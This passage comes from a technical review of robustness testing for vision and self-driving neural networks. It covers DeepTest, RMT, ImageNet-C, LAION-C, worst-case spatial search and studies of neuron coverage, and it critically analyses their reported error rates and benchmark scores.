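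The simple transformations mostly cause moderate deviations, which stop counting as errors as the tolerance λ grows, but the guided search keeps more than half of its errors even at λ = 10. The search produced only 1,339 images from 100 seeds (254 for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo), so if the errors come from those images, 61% of the images count as failures at λ = 5. Either the networks fail badly on stacked transformations, or many of the stacked pictures no longer match their labels, and the error counts alone are not enough to tell which.

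### False alarms

To find out how many of the reports were wrong, Tian and colleagues looked through the images themselves. They judged 130 of the 6,339 to be false positives, pictures on which the network's answer was in fact safe. That is 2% overall, but the rate varies by type of change:

- 8.2% for simple transformations (27 of 330)
- 5.6% for guided search (46 of 820)
- 3.1% for rain (23 of 741)
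- 0.8% for fog (34 of 4,448)

The overall rate is thus low largely because there are so many fog images. Tian and colleagues concede that the check was subjective and approximate, although all four of them agreed on the result. They were also judging the false alarms of a tool they had built, which is not ideal. Stacked transformations are hard to judge because the checker must decide what a safe steering angle would be for an image that has been sheared, shifted and brightened. Nobody checked the images that passed, so the number of missed errors is unknown, and with a tolerance of 13.7 degrees it could be large.

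### Retraining Epoch

Tian and colleagues next tried to repair the Epoch network. They added fog and rain to the pictures from one recorded drive and retrained Epoch on its original training data plus a random 66% of the altered pictures. On the other 34%, its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. On the unaltered versions of the test pictures, it fell from 0.10 to 0.09.

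These gains are large, but the random split makes them hard to interpret, because Epoch could do well by memorising the retraining images. The images are video frames, taken at about 20 per second from each camera, judging by the figures Du and colleagues give for the training drives. A random two thirds of the frames went into the retraining set, so nearly nine in ten test frames had an immediate neighbour there that showed almost the same view under the same artificial weather.

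One result supports this. After retraining, Epoch was more accurate in rain (an error of 0.07) than in clear weather (0.09) on the same stretch of road. Rain should, if anything, make steering harder, but the added pictures showed this road only in rain and fog, not in clear weather. Splitting the data by drive, so that the test pictures came from a different road, would have shown whether Epoch had learned to cope with rain.

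Training on altered pictures does not always help. Du and colleagues trained one network design with three strengths of alteration. Its root mean square error was 0.09 with minimal changes, 0.10 with moderate ones and 0.19 with heavy ones, which included rotations of up to 30 degrees. They suggest that longer training might have changed this ranking. Oinar and Kim found that their networks tended to output values close to zero for every frame when they shifted training pictures horizontally by 30 to 60 pixels, but not when they shifted them by 5 to 10 pixels.

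### What DeepTest says about coverage

Tian and colleagues make two claims for neuron coverage, and the data support one better than the other. First, they claim that coverage varies with what the network does. They measured coverage separately for each picture and computed its rank correlation with the steering angle (1 means the two always rise together, −1 means one always falls as the other rises, and 0 means neither tendency). The correlation was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch, all statistically significant.

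With thousands of pictures, even a very weak correlation is statistically significant. A correlation of −0.10 means that the ranking by coverage accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking by angle. Only Epoch shows a strong correlation, and it has the opposite sign. Coverage also differed between left and right turns, but Tian and colleagues class that difference as negligible in size for Chauffeur and Rambo as a whole.

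Even a strong correlation between the number of active neurons and the steering angle would not show that tests which raise coverage find more failures. Two pictures can activate the same number of neurons without sharing any, so that number doesn't measure how different a picture is from others. The experiment also measured steering angles rather than errors.

The second claim is that combined transformations raise coverage by about 100% over the seed images. The table behind it lists five networks, counting Rambo's three parts separately and leaving out Chauffeur's memory network:

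| Network | 100 seed images | 7,000 images, one transformation each | Guided search | Gain of guided search over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, convolutional part | 46% | 75% | 88% | 90% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% | 104% |
| Rambo, part 1 | 44% | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Rambo, part 2 | 30% | 58% | 70% | 134% |
| Rambo, part 3 | 97% | 97% | 98% | 1.1% |

The average gain is 75%. It would be 94% without the third part of Rambo, which had almost no inactive neurons left to reach.

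The guided search needed few images, with 221 guided images covering more of Epoch's neurons than 7,000 unguided ones. But each guided image also combined several transformations, so guidance alone may not explain the difference. Tian and colleagues did not run the proper comparison, which would have used random combinations of transformations, kept whether or not they raised coverage. Most of the reported errors did not depend on the search, since 82% came from fog and rain that DeepTest laid over existing images.

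### Rules under which the output should change

All of DeepTest's rules require the steering angle to stay about the same. They can expose a network that reacts to something irrelevant, such as rain, but not one that fails to react to something new, such as a pedestrian at the kerb. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents RMT (rule-based metamorphic testing), a tool for finding the second kind of failure.

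A tester types a rule in English, for example that if a pedestrian appears on the roadside, the car should slow down by at least 30%. A parser picks out the object, the operation (add, remove or replace) and the expected change, and turns the sentence into an inequality:

(v₁ − v₂) / v₁ ≥ 0.3,

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds that the network predicts before and after the change. To add the pedestrian, the program cuts one out of another picture and pastes it in at the edge of the road. For removing lane lines or turning day into night it uses generative models. Because RMT compares two outputs of the same network, it needs no human label for the correct speed or angle, though it does need pictures in which someone has marked what each pixel shows.

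Deng and colleagues tried seven rules on three networks: Epoch, and two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet101, that they had adapted to driving. They trained all three on a driving dataset called A2D2 and made 3,846 altered pictures from 942 test pictures. These are the shares that broke each rule:

| Change and expected reaction | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the roadside: slow down | 55.3% | 8.7% | 12.8% |
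| Speed-limit sign: slow down | 57.4% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Pedestrian: slow down by at least 30% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Pedestrian, then a closer one: slow down, then slow down more | 71.3% | 34.3% | 22.1% |
| No lane lines: keep the angle | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Trees instead of buildings: keep the angle | 1.5% | 42.4% | 0% |
| Night: slow down | 93.1% | 29.0% | 24.0% |

(A second table in the paper gives 86.5% for VGG16 on the pedestrian rule. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the rule with the closer pedestrian is stricter and VGG16 broke it on only 34.3% of pictures.)

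On ordinary test pictures the three networks had nearly the same average error, between 3.0 and 3.3 for speed and about 2.7 for the steering angle, but they differed clearly on the rules. Epoch rarely changed its steering when the scenery changed, but it didn't reliably slow down for pedestrians. Its 55% score is close to what a network would get if adding a pedestrian raised or lowered its speed at random.

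The other two networks do better on the pedestrian rule only because any decrease in speed counts as slowing down. When Deng and colleagues required a decrease of at least 10%, ResNet101's failure rate rose from 12.8% to 88.9%. It usually slowed down for pedestrians, but by less than 10%. The results therefore depend on the tolerance as much as DeepTest's results depend on λ, and testers set the tolerance very differently. For the steering rules, Deng and colleagues allowed a deviation of 1.39 degrees, which is a tenth of DeepTest's tolerance on the generous reading and less than half of it on the strict reading.

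They also recreated DeepTest's rain with public code and applied it to their 942 test pictures. VGG16's steering changed too much on 53% of them, Epoch's on two pictures and ResNet101's on none. As with Rambo in fog, the number of errors depended far more on the network than on the weather.

Rules that require a change also produce false alarms. A driver needs to brake for a speed-limit sign only when above the limit, and may reasonably pass a pedestrian on the pavement without slowing by 30%. Deng and colleagues asked 64 people recruited online, nearly all of them experienced drivers, to rate VGG16's answers from 1 (pretty unreasonable) to 7 (pretty reasonable). For most rules, the answers that RMT had flagged as violations received a median rating of 6, so the raters generally found them reasonable. The sample contained few flagged answers, only about 5% of the cases for the pedestrian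 rules. They made up about a third of the cases for the tree and night rules, where their average ratings were 4 and 5, lower than for the answers that had passed. Deng and colleagues conclude that the drivers consistently regarded the violations as potential errors, but the ratings support this for those two rules at most.

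## Fixed benchmarks, worst-case search and retraining

The error counts from DeepXplore and DeepTest are hard to compare because they depend on how long the program searched and how strict its rule for counting errors was. A fixed set of altered pictures avoids this problem, since researchers run every network on the same pictures and report the share each one gets wrong.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard set of this kind. They applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation pictures:

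- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption type has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions and supply four others, including mud-like spatter, for tuning a network before the final test.

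Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate at severity s of corruption c, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

The mean over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Suppose AlexNet's error rates at the five severities of fog are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and a newer network's are 30, 40, 50, 70 and 80%. The sums are 350 and 270, so the newer network's corruption error for fog is 270/350, or 77%. This figure is relative to AlexNet's errors, and the newer network gets 54% of the foggy pictures wrong.

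A second score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error rate on clean pictures, so it measures how much corruption raises the error rate. If the clean error rates in the example are 43.5% for AlexNet and 24% for the newer network, the total increases are 132.5 and 150 points, and the newer network's relative score is 113%. The newer network makes fewer errors in fog than AlexNet, but fog raises its error rate by more.

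Among the networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, ResNet-50 showed this pattern. DenseNet and ResNeXt, which build on the ResNet design, had lower error rates than AlexNet and also lost less under corruption:

| Network | Error on clean pictures | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
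| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. But the relative score is a little unfair to accurate networks, because they have more accuracy to lose. If a corruption made both networks get every picture wrong, ResNet-50 would lose 76 points and AlexNet only 56.5, giving ResNet-50 a relative score of 135%. The comparison between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 is more informative. DenseNet-121 makes more errors on clean pictures but fewer on corrupted ones, so choosing by clean accuracy alone would favor the wrong network for bad conditions.

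A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, checks whether a network's prediction stays the same through a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames. When images gradually changed size, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. The test checks a metamorphic relation, so it needs no labels.

### What the average leaves out

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Their benchmark gives all 15 types equal weight, since nobody has measured the real frequencies. Frosted glass counts as much as fog, so the mean corruption error (mCE) can't be used to calculate an expected number of errors on the road.

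The benchmark also tests a model on each corrupted picture without letting it adapt to earlier ones. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an argument that ImageNet-C therefore underestimates robustness in many applications, because a deployed system can encounter the same corruption repeatedly. For example, a car that drives through fog for an hour records thousands of foggy frames and could adapt to them.

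A more basic limit is that average accuracy over the 75 settings gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, the share of pictures that a network gets right at every setting. A network with an average error of 20% may fail on the same fifth of the pictures at every setting and get the other 80% right throughout. But its errors may also be spread evenly, so that it gets every picture wrong at 15 of the 75 settings and its worst-case accuracy is zero. The benchmark also omits intermediate severities and combinations such as fog with motion blur.

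### Driving scenes

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applies the same 15 corruptions to images for object detectors, networks that draw a labelled box around each object, such as a car or pedestrian. One of its three benchmarks, Cityscapes-C, consists of street scenes. The paper scores detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, places boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

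Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, scored 36.4 on clean street scenes and averaged 12.2 on corrupted ones, about a third of its clean score. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it kept half of its clean score. Michaelis and colleagues note that the street scenes contain many small objects.

Detectors that scored higher on clean images still lost about as many points on corrupted ones. On COCO, a larger image-processing network inside Faster R-CNN raised the score from 36.3 to 41.3 on clean images and from 18.2 to 23.4 on corrupted images, so the loss stayed at about 18 points.

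Michaelis and colleagues also found a weak tendency for corruptions that change the pixels more to do less damage (a correlation of 0.45 between the size of the pixel change and the share of performance kept). Fog and brightness change every pixel but leave edges and textures mostly intact, while impulse noise changes few pixels but greatly reduces performance. This is further evidence that pixel distance is a poor measure of how serious an image change is.

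### Why newer networks needed a new benchmark

These scores date from 2019 and describe networks trained on curated collections such as ImageNet. Later networks learned from billions of web pictures, many of them blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests such networks on anything unfamiliar. They searched LAION, a large public collection of web pictures, and easily found examples resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. On a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes, modern networks lost little accuracy even as the corruptions became more severe.

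A high score on ImageNet-C can therefore mean that a network copes with new conditions, or only that it was trained on the ones in the benchmark. The difference may not matter to a user who cares about fog, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to predict how the network will behave in conditions nobody anticipated.

Li and colleagues responded with six distortions that they expected to be rare on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid. They tested 58 vision networks on more than 130,000 distorted pictures, and gave a smaller sample to two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They report that the benchmark significantly challenged current models, including these two. Those two models date from 2024, so the result doesn't describe the models of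 2026. The low scores were also partly due to the test's design, since Li and colleagues increased the strongest distortions until either people or a standard network could only guess.

Li and colleagues also showed the pictures to 19 people in a laboratory. The best networks matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, although people beat every network on the strongest version of the distortion that redraws the picture in bent vertical lines. In similar experiments a few years earlier, people had been far ahead. This is good evidence of progress on unfamiliar input, but the six distortions were designed to be novel rather than realistic, and none resembles weather or a badly adjusted camera.

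### Searching for the worst setting

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured both the average and the worst case on the same networks. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of about 10% of the picture's width and height. Each altered picture thus has three parameters: an angle and two shifts. They compared three ways of searching for a setting that makes the network fail:

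- **Gradient steps.** The program starts at a random setting and takes 200 small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error. It computes the gradient for the three parameters, not for the individual pixels.
- **Worst of k.** The program tries k random settings and keeps the worst. Engstrom and colleagues used k = 10.
- **Grid.** The program tries 31 angles, two degrees apart, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, which makes 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 settings.

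The table shows the accuracy remaining after each search and, for comparison, the accuracy at a single random setting. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
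| Grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The digit classifier is 94% accurate at a random setting, but for nearly three quarters of the digits, the grid contains a setting at which it is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the grid contains such a setting for almost every picture.

The gradient search did surprisingly badly. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps achieved about as much as one random draw. If computing a gradient takes about as much compute as running the network, 200 steps use roughly half as much compute as the whole grid and 40 times as much as ten random draws.

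Engstrom and colleagues explain this by plotting the network's error against angle and shift. The plots show many small peaks, and a search that climbs the nearest one usually stops at an angle and shift at which the network still classifies the image correctly. For MNIST, the plots have fewer peaks but large flat regions where the gradient gives the search no direction. The angles that cause failures also don't form one continuous range. For example, a network may fail at 8 degrees, succeed at 12 and fail again at 20.

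Gradients work well when a search can change every pixel independently, and different starting points usually lead to similarly damaging changes. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the small peaks are such an obstacle for rotations and shifts because these have so few parameters. Having few parameters also makes it practical to try a whole grid of settings, which is impossible with thousands of pixels. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that a grid of 775 settings finds the most failures for rotations and shifts. Accuracy under this grid attack is still only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

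Rotating and shifting a picture cuts off its edges, so the network may fail because part of the object is missing. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each picture on a larger black canvas before transforming it, so that nothing was lost, and training networks on such pictures. Accuracy under the grid search was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

They also confirmed that training a network to resist norm-bounded perturbations does little to protect it against rotation and shifting. On MNIST, such a network had an accuracy of 1.2% under the grid search, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy was 6.0%, compared with 2.8% for an ordinary network.

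### Some pictures are weak

The results for ten random draws show that failures are concentrated in certain pictures. Of the ImageNet pictures, 47.8% were classified correctly in all ten draws. If every picture had the same 63.4% chance of a correct answer at each random setting, only about 1% would have been.

*Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (Zhong, Tian and Ray, 2020) studies these differences between pictures. It defines a picture's neighbour accuracy as the share of images the network classifies correctly among the original and its randomly rotated and shifted versions. It calls a picture weak if this share is below a threshold, usually 75%. At 75%, the network may still misclassify up to a quarter of the versions of a picture that isn't weak, so the picture isn't necessarily locally robust in the sense used here.

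On CIFAR-10, 42% of the test pictures were weak, and 20% failed at more than half of the settings. Much of the weakness seems to come from the picture and not the network. For 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures, neighbour accuracy differed by less than 20 points between any two of the three networks tested. (Pictures that every network handles perfectly account for some of this agreement.)

Zhong and colleagues found that weak pictures also differ from strong ones in the output of the network's second-to-last layer. Weak pictures tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, while strong ones lie closer to the centre of their own class. They trained a small second network to predict from this output alone whether a picture is weak. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, it found about 75% of the weak pictures, and 83% of the pictures it flagged were weak. Flagging the pictures on which the classifier had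 low confidence was equally precise but found only about a quarter of the weak ones, because the classifier labels many weak pictures correctly and confidently until they are tilted.

Their other detector needs no access to the network's internal values. It runs the network on 15 random versions of a picture and flags the picture if the answers vary too much. Its average F1, which combines the share of weak pictures found with the share of flags that are right, was 96.5%, compared with 76.9% for the trained detector. This result is less impressive because the detector tries out the same kind of changes whose effects it is supposed to predict. It would also miss a picture whose versions all received the same wrong answer.

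Zhong and colleagues then tried the trained detector on three driving networks, with artificial rain and fog and DeepTest's rule for an error at λ = 3. The results varied widely:

| Driving network | F1 of the detector | F1 of random flags |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 78.9% | 58.6% |
| DAVE-2 | 54.1% | 19.3% |
| Chauffeur | 41.7% | 14.6% |

Epoch has the highest score partly because so many of its pictures are weak that even flagging them at random would often be right. For Chauffeur, half the flags were false alarms. That might be good enough for choosing seed images for further testing, but a car that slowed down at every flag would often slow down unnecessarily.

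### Does retraining transfer?

In DeepTest, retraining Epoch reduced its errors in artificial fog and rain, but Tian and colleagues tested it on the same kinds of fog and rain they had trained it on. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested whether such gains carry over to other changes. They trained copies of one network from scratch, each on a single kind of image, such as blurred or low-contrast, and tested every copy on all the kinds.

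Each network beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on, but training on one distortion did not generally help with others and sometimes hurt. The clearest case involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either did little better than guessing on the other.

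Training on more distortions didn't make networks robust to new ones. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight distortions each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. The networks resisted the distortions they were trained on but were only 11 to 14% accurate on the omitted noise. Guessing among the 16 classes would give 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. The experiment used a single network design and about a fifth of the usual ImageNet training images, so it leaves open whether more varied training would do better.

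Later results are more encouraging. Michaelis and colleagues added a copy of each training picture with its textures replaced by those of a randomly chosen painting. This raised Faster R-CNN's score on Cityscapes-C from 12.2 to 17.2, even though the training included none of the 15 corruptions. The score on clean scenes hardly changed. In dense artificial fog designed to look realistic, the score rose from 18.7 to 26.2. When a detector trained on daytime scenes was tested on real night-time pictures, the score rose only from 21.5 to 22.5. The method plausibly helps because the paintings make texture an unreliable clue, so the network has to rely more on shape, which most corruptions leave intact.

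Not every such gain is real transfer. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, which found that some training methods did well on ImageNet-C only because their altered pictures resembled its corruptions. Their own distortions are a stricter test. They took a large network trained on two billion web pictures and measured its accuracy before and after further training on the six distortions:

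| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The "before" figures are far above the 6% expected from guessing, so large-scale training transfers to unfamiliar distortions much better than the training in the 2018 experiment did. But training on the exact distortion still added as much as 43 points, so the network had been missing a lot of usable information.

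Retraining can also improve the average without improving the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues retrained their networks in two ways. One applied a random rotation and shift to each training picture. The other drew ten random settings each time and trained on the one with the largest error, which took about six times as long. The results on ImageNet were:

| Training | Unaltered | One random setting | Grid |
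|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random settings | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Training with random rotations and shifts raised accuracy on randomly rotated and shifted pictures by five points, but it raised accuracy under the grid search by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten. When the grid contained only shifts, accuracy under the search fell from 60.4% to 45.7%. A benchmark that reported only the average over rotations and shifts would have shown an improvement.

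Random settings worked much better on the smaller pictures, raising accuracy under the grid search from 26% to 96% on MNIST and from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10. Training on the worst of ten raised accuracy further, to 97% and 69%. Engstrom and colleagues got their best results by also taking a vote among the network's predictions for several randomly altered copies of each input, which brought accuracy under the grid search to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

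## Studies of whether neuron coverage predicts finding errors

DeepXplore and DeepTest both favour images that activate new neurons, on the assumption that such images reveal more errors. The assumption comes from ordinary software testing. A faulty line of code can't cause a failure until a test executes it, so tests that execute more lines should reveal more faults. Even for ordinary programs the evidence is mixed. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which found that code coverage did not correlate strongly with how well tests detect faults.

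A neuron is only loosely analogous to a line of code. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* that executing a new statement exercises new functionality, but activating a new neuron may not, because the network's behaviour may depend on the whole pattern of activations. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether coverage predicts errors.

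### Finer measures of coverage

A few dozen pictures can bring neuron coverage to its maximum, so researchers looked for criteria that are harder to satisfy. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, run the training pictures through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron n, written low_n and high_n. They divide the interval between them into k equal sections. The k-multisection neuron coverage of a test set T is

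KMNC(T) = Σ_n (number of sections of n that T reaches) / (k · |N|),

where N is the set of neurons. Suppose a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5. Three test pictures with outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach the first and fourth sections, so this neuron's coverage is 40%.

Neuron boundary coverage looks outside the interval:

NBC(T) = (|U| + |L|) / (2 · |N|),

where U contains the neurons that at least one test picture drives above high_n, and L contains those that at least one picture drives below low_n. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper side, |U| / |N|.

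Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compare each test picture with the training data. They record the outputs of a chosen group of neurons as a list, a(x), and estimate how common such a list was in training:

f(x) = (1/M) · Σ_i K(a(x) − a(x_i)).

The sum runs over the M training pictures, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two lists are equal. A low f(x) means high surprise. A second version uses the distance between the lists instead. They think a good test is "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". To measure coverage, they set an upper limit on surprise, divide the range below it into buckets, and compute the share of buckets that the test set reaches.

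Yuan and colleagues, in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), proposed a criterion called NLC that has no threshold or number of sections to choose. For a layer with m neurons it is

NLC_layer = (1/m²) · Σ_i Σ_j |cov(i, j)|,

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of the outputs of neurons i and j over the test set, a measure of how far they vary together. The figure for the network is the sum over its layers. Yuan and colleagues drew up eight requirements for a coverage criterion, such as reflecting correlations between neurons and the distribution of outputs in a layer, and concluded that only NLC met them all.

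### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the altered inputs that raise coverage and alters them further, much as DeepTest's guided search does. *DeepHunter* (2018) applies this method to networks and lets the tester choose among six coverage criteria. According to Yan and colleagues, it changes contrast, brightness, blur and noise, and shifts, scales, shears and rotates pictures. It discards a picture if any pixel changes by more than a set limit. This filter suits brightness changes better than rotations, which often change some pixels by a large amount.

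Later fuzzers mostly changed the search method. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes two of them. DeepSmartFuzzer uses a tree search to choose a sequence of changes, and DeepEvolution evolves a population of changes.

DeepHunter raised coverage and found errors, but, as with DeepTest's guided search, only a comparison with random selection could show that the coverage rule helped. Ma and colleagues originally supported their finer criteria by adding adversarial examples to a test set and finding that coverage rose. Under these criteria, however, adding pictures can never lower coverage. The experiment shows that error-causing pictures reach new sections, but it doesn't show that pictures reaching new sections cause errors.

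Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised this objection early, in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout the space that the criteria divide into regions, while natural images were sparse in it. If every region contains errors, reaching a new one does little to help find them. They concluded that earlier tools probably found errors because their searches aimed at errors, not because coverage was high.

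### Correlation with robustness

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) was the first large test of the hypothesis. Dong and colleagues trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the images from each attack, for a total of 100 networks including the originals. For each network, they computed eight coverage criteria and several estimates of its resistance to norm-bounded changes, including the CLEVER score, which estimates the size of the smallest change that could alter the network's answer.

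They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two measures put every pair of networks in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. Tau for neuron coverage and the CLEVER score was between −0.29 and −0.16. A tau of −0.29 means that the two measures put about 65% of the pairs in opposite orders. The only positive correlation between coverage and robustness was a weak one, for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

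This part of the study doesn't quite test the hypothesis, because Dong and colleagues used the same test set for every network trained on a given dataset. They learned whether networks with more active neurons are more robust, but a tester wants to know whether one test set finds more errors than another in the same network. Their second analysis comes closer, because it measured how much the attack images raised coverage and how much retraining on those images improved robustness. For none of the coverage criteria were the two increases positively correlated. They suggest that retraining produces something like a new network, so a test that exposes an error doesn't lead to a repair as it does for a program.

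Yan and colleagues compared images from coverage-guided tools with images from gradient-based attacks, using eight networks and three datasets. Retraining on images with higher coverage did not consistently make networks more robust. The coverage-guided tools made larger and more visible changes than the gradient-based attacks. Retraining on images from the coverage-guided tools protected a network against the same kinds of change but not against gradient-based attacks, and retraining on gradient-based images did not protect it against the coverage-guided tools.

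A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed that the coverage-driven method was less effective than the gradient-based ones, and that retraining on gradient-based images did not repair the errors found by the coverage-driven method. This is a reason to keep testing with blur and rotation where those changes matter. However, the errors should be credited to the transformations, because neither study shows that the coverage rule was needed to find them.

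### Making coverage the goal

Harel-Canada and colleagues took a more direct approach and raised coverage on purpose. They added a term to two standard attacks that rewards a layer for spreading its activation evenly over its neurons, and varied the weight of this term from 0 to 100,000. With eight networks, including two driving networks, they generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They then computed the correlation between neuron coverage and three properties of a test set:

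- **Errors found:** the share of images on which the attack succeeded.
- **Naturalness:** two standard scores for generated images, one of which measures the distance from the original pictures.
- **Output balance:** how evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes.

For each property, they calculated 64 correlations across different networks, attacks and activation thresholds, and for naturalness also across the two scores. They counted a correlation as strong if it was 0.7 or higher.

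| Property | Strong correlation in the hoped-for direction | Correlation in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output balance | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average without the coverage term and on 35% when that term had its highest weight. DeepXplore's own experiment had shown a similar but smaller loss. Some loss is to be expected, because optimizing for two goals at once leaves less freedom to optimize for either.

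The correlations support a milder conclusion than the abstract's claim that higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected. Averaged over the networks, seven of the eight correlations between coverage and errors found are within 0.1 of zero. One network, a ResNet, had moderate positive correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 in most settings. The 64 results aren't independent, because they include four thresholds applied to the same images. Coverage looks like a poor predictor of errors here, but the evidence that higher coverage does harm is stronger for naturalness and balance than for errors found.

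Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each handwritten digit and altered them to raise neuron coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as 8s. This imbalance arises because 8s activate more neurons than other digits do, so altering images until the network classifies them as 8s is an easy way to raise coverage.

They also examined images from DeepXplore and DeepTest and found that many driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels, so some of the errors the two tools counted come from images that nobody could steer by.

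### Stronger changes raise both figures

As white images suggest, the main confound in this literature is the strength of the image change. A stronger change pushes neurons further from their usual outputs, which can raise coverage, and it also makes the picture harder to classify. Suppose a tester makes ten test sets by adding 10 grey levels to every pixel and ten more by adding 80. The first ten sets each have about 40% coverage and three errors, and the second ten each have about 60% coverage and 20 errors. The tester could predict the number of errors from the brightness increase alone. Over all 20 sets, coverage and errors are still almost perfectly correlated, even if they are unrelated among sets with the same brightness increase.

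Coverage can rise even when a change to the image cannot alter the network's answer. In a ReLU network whose neurons add no constants, multiplying every pixel by 1.5 without clipping any multiplies every neuron's output by 1.5, including the class scores. The answer stays the same, but many neurons may exceed their highest output in training and count towards boundary coverage.

A study can control for the confound by comparing test sets of the same size, made with the same transformation at the same strength. For a fuzzer, this means drawing changes from the same distribution and varying only the rule for keeping images. Harel-Canada and colleagues held the number of images constant but pooled different attack strengths. One attack's limit ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 in the maximum norm, about three to ten times the common 8/255. If stronger attacks raised both coverage and the number of errors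 found, pooling should have favoured the hypothesis, so the near-zero average correlations are stronger evidence against it.

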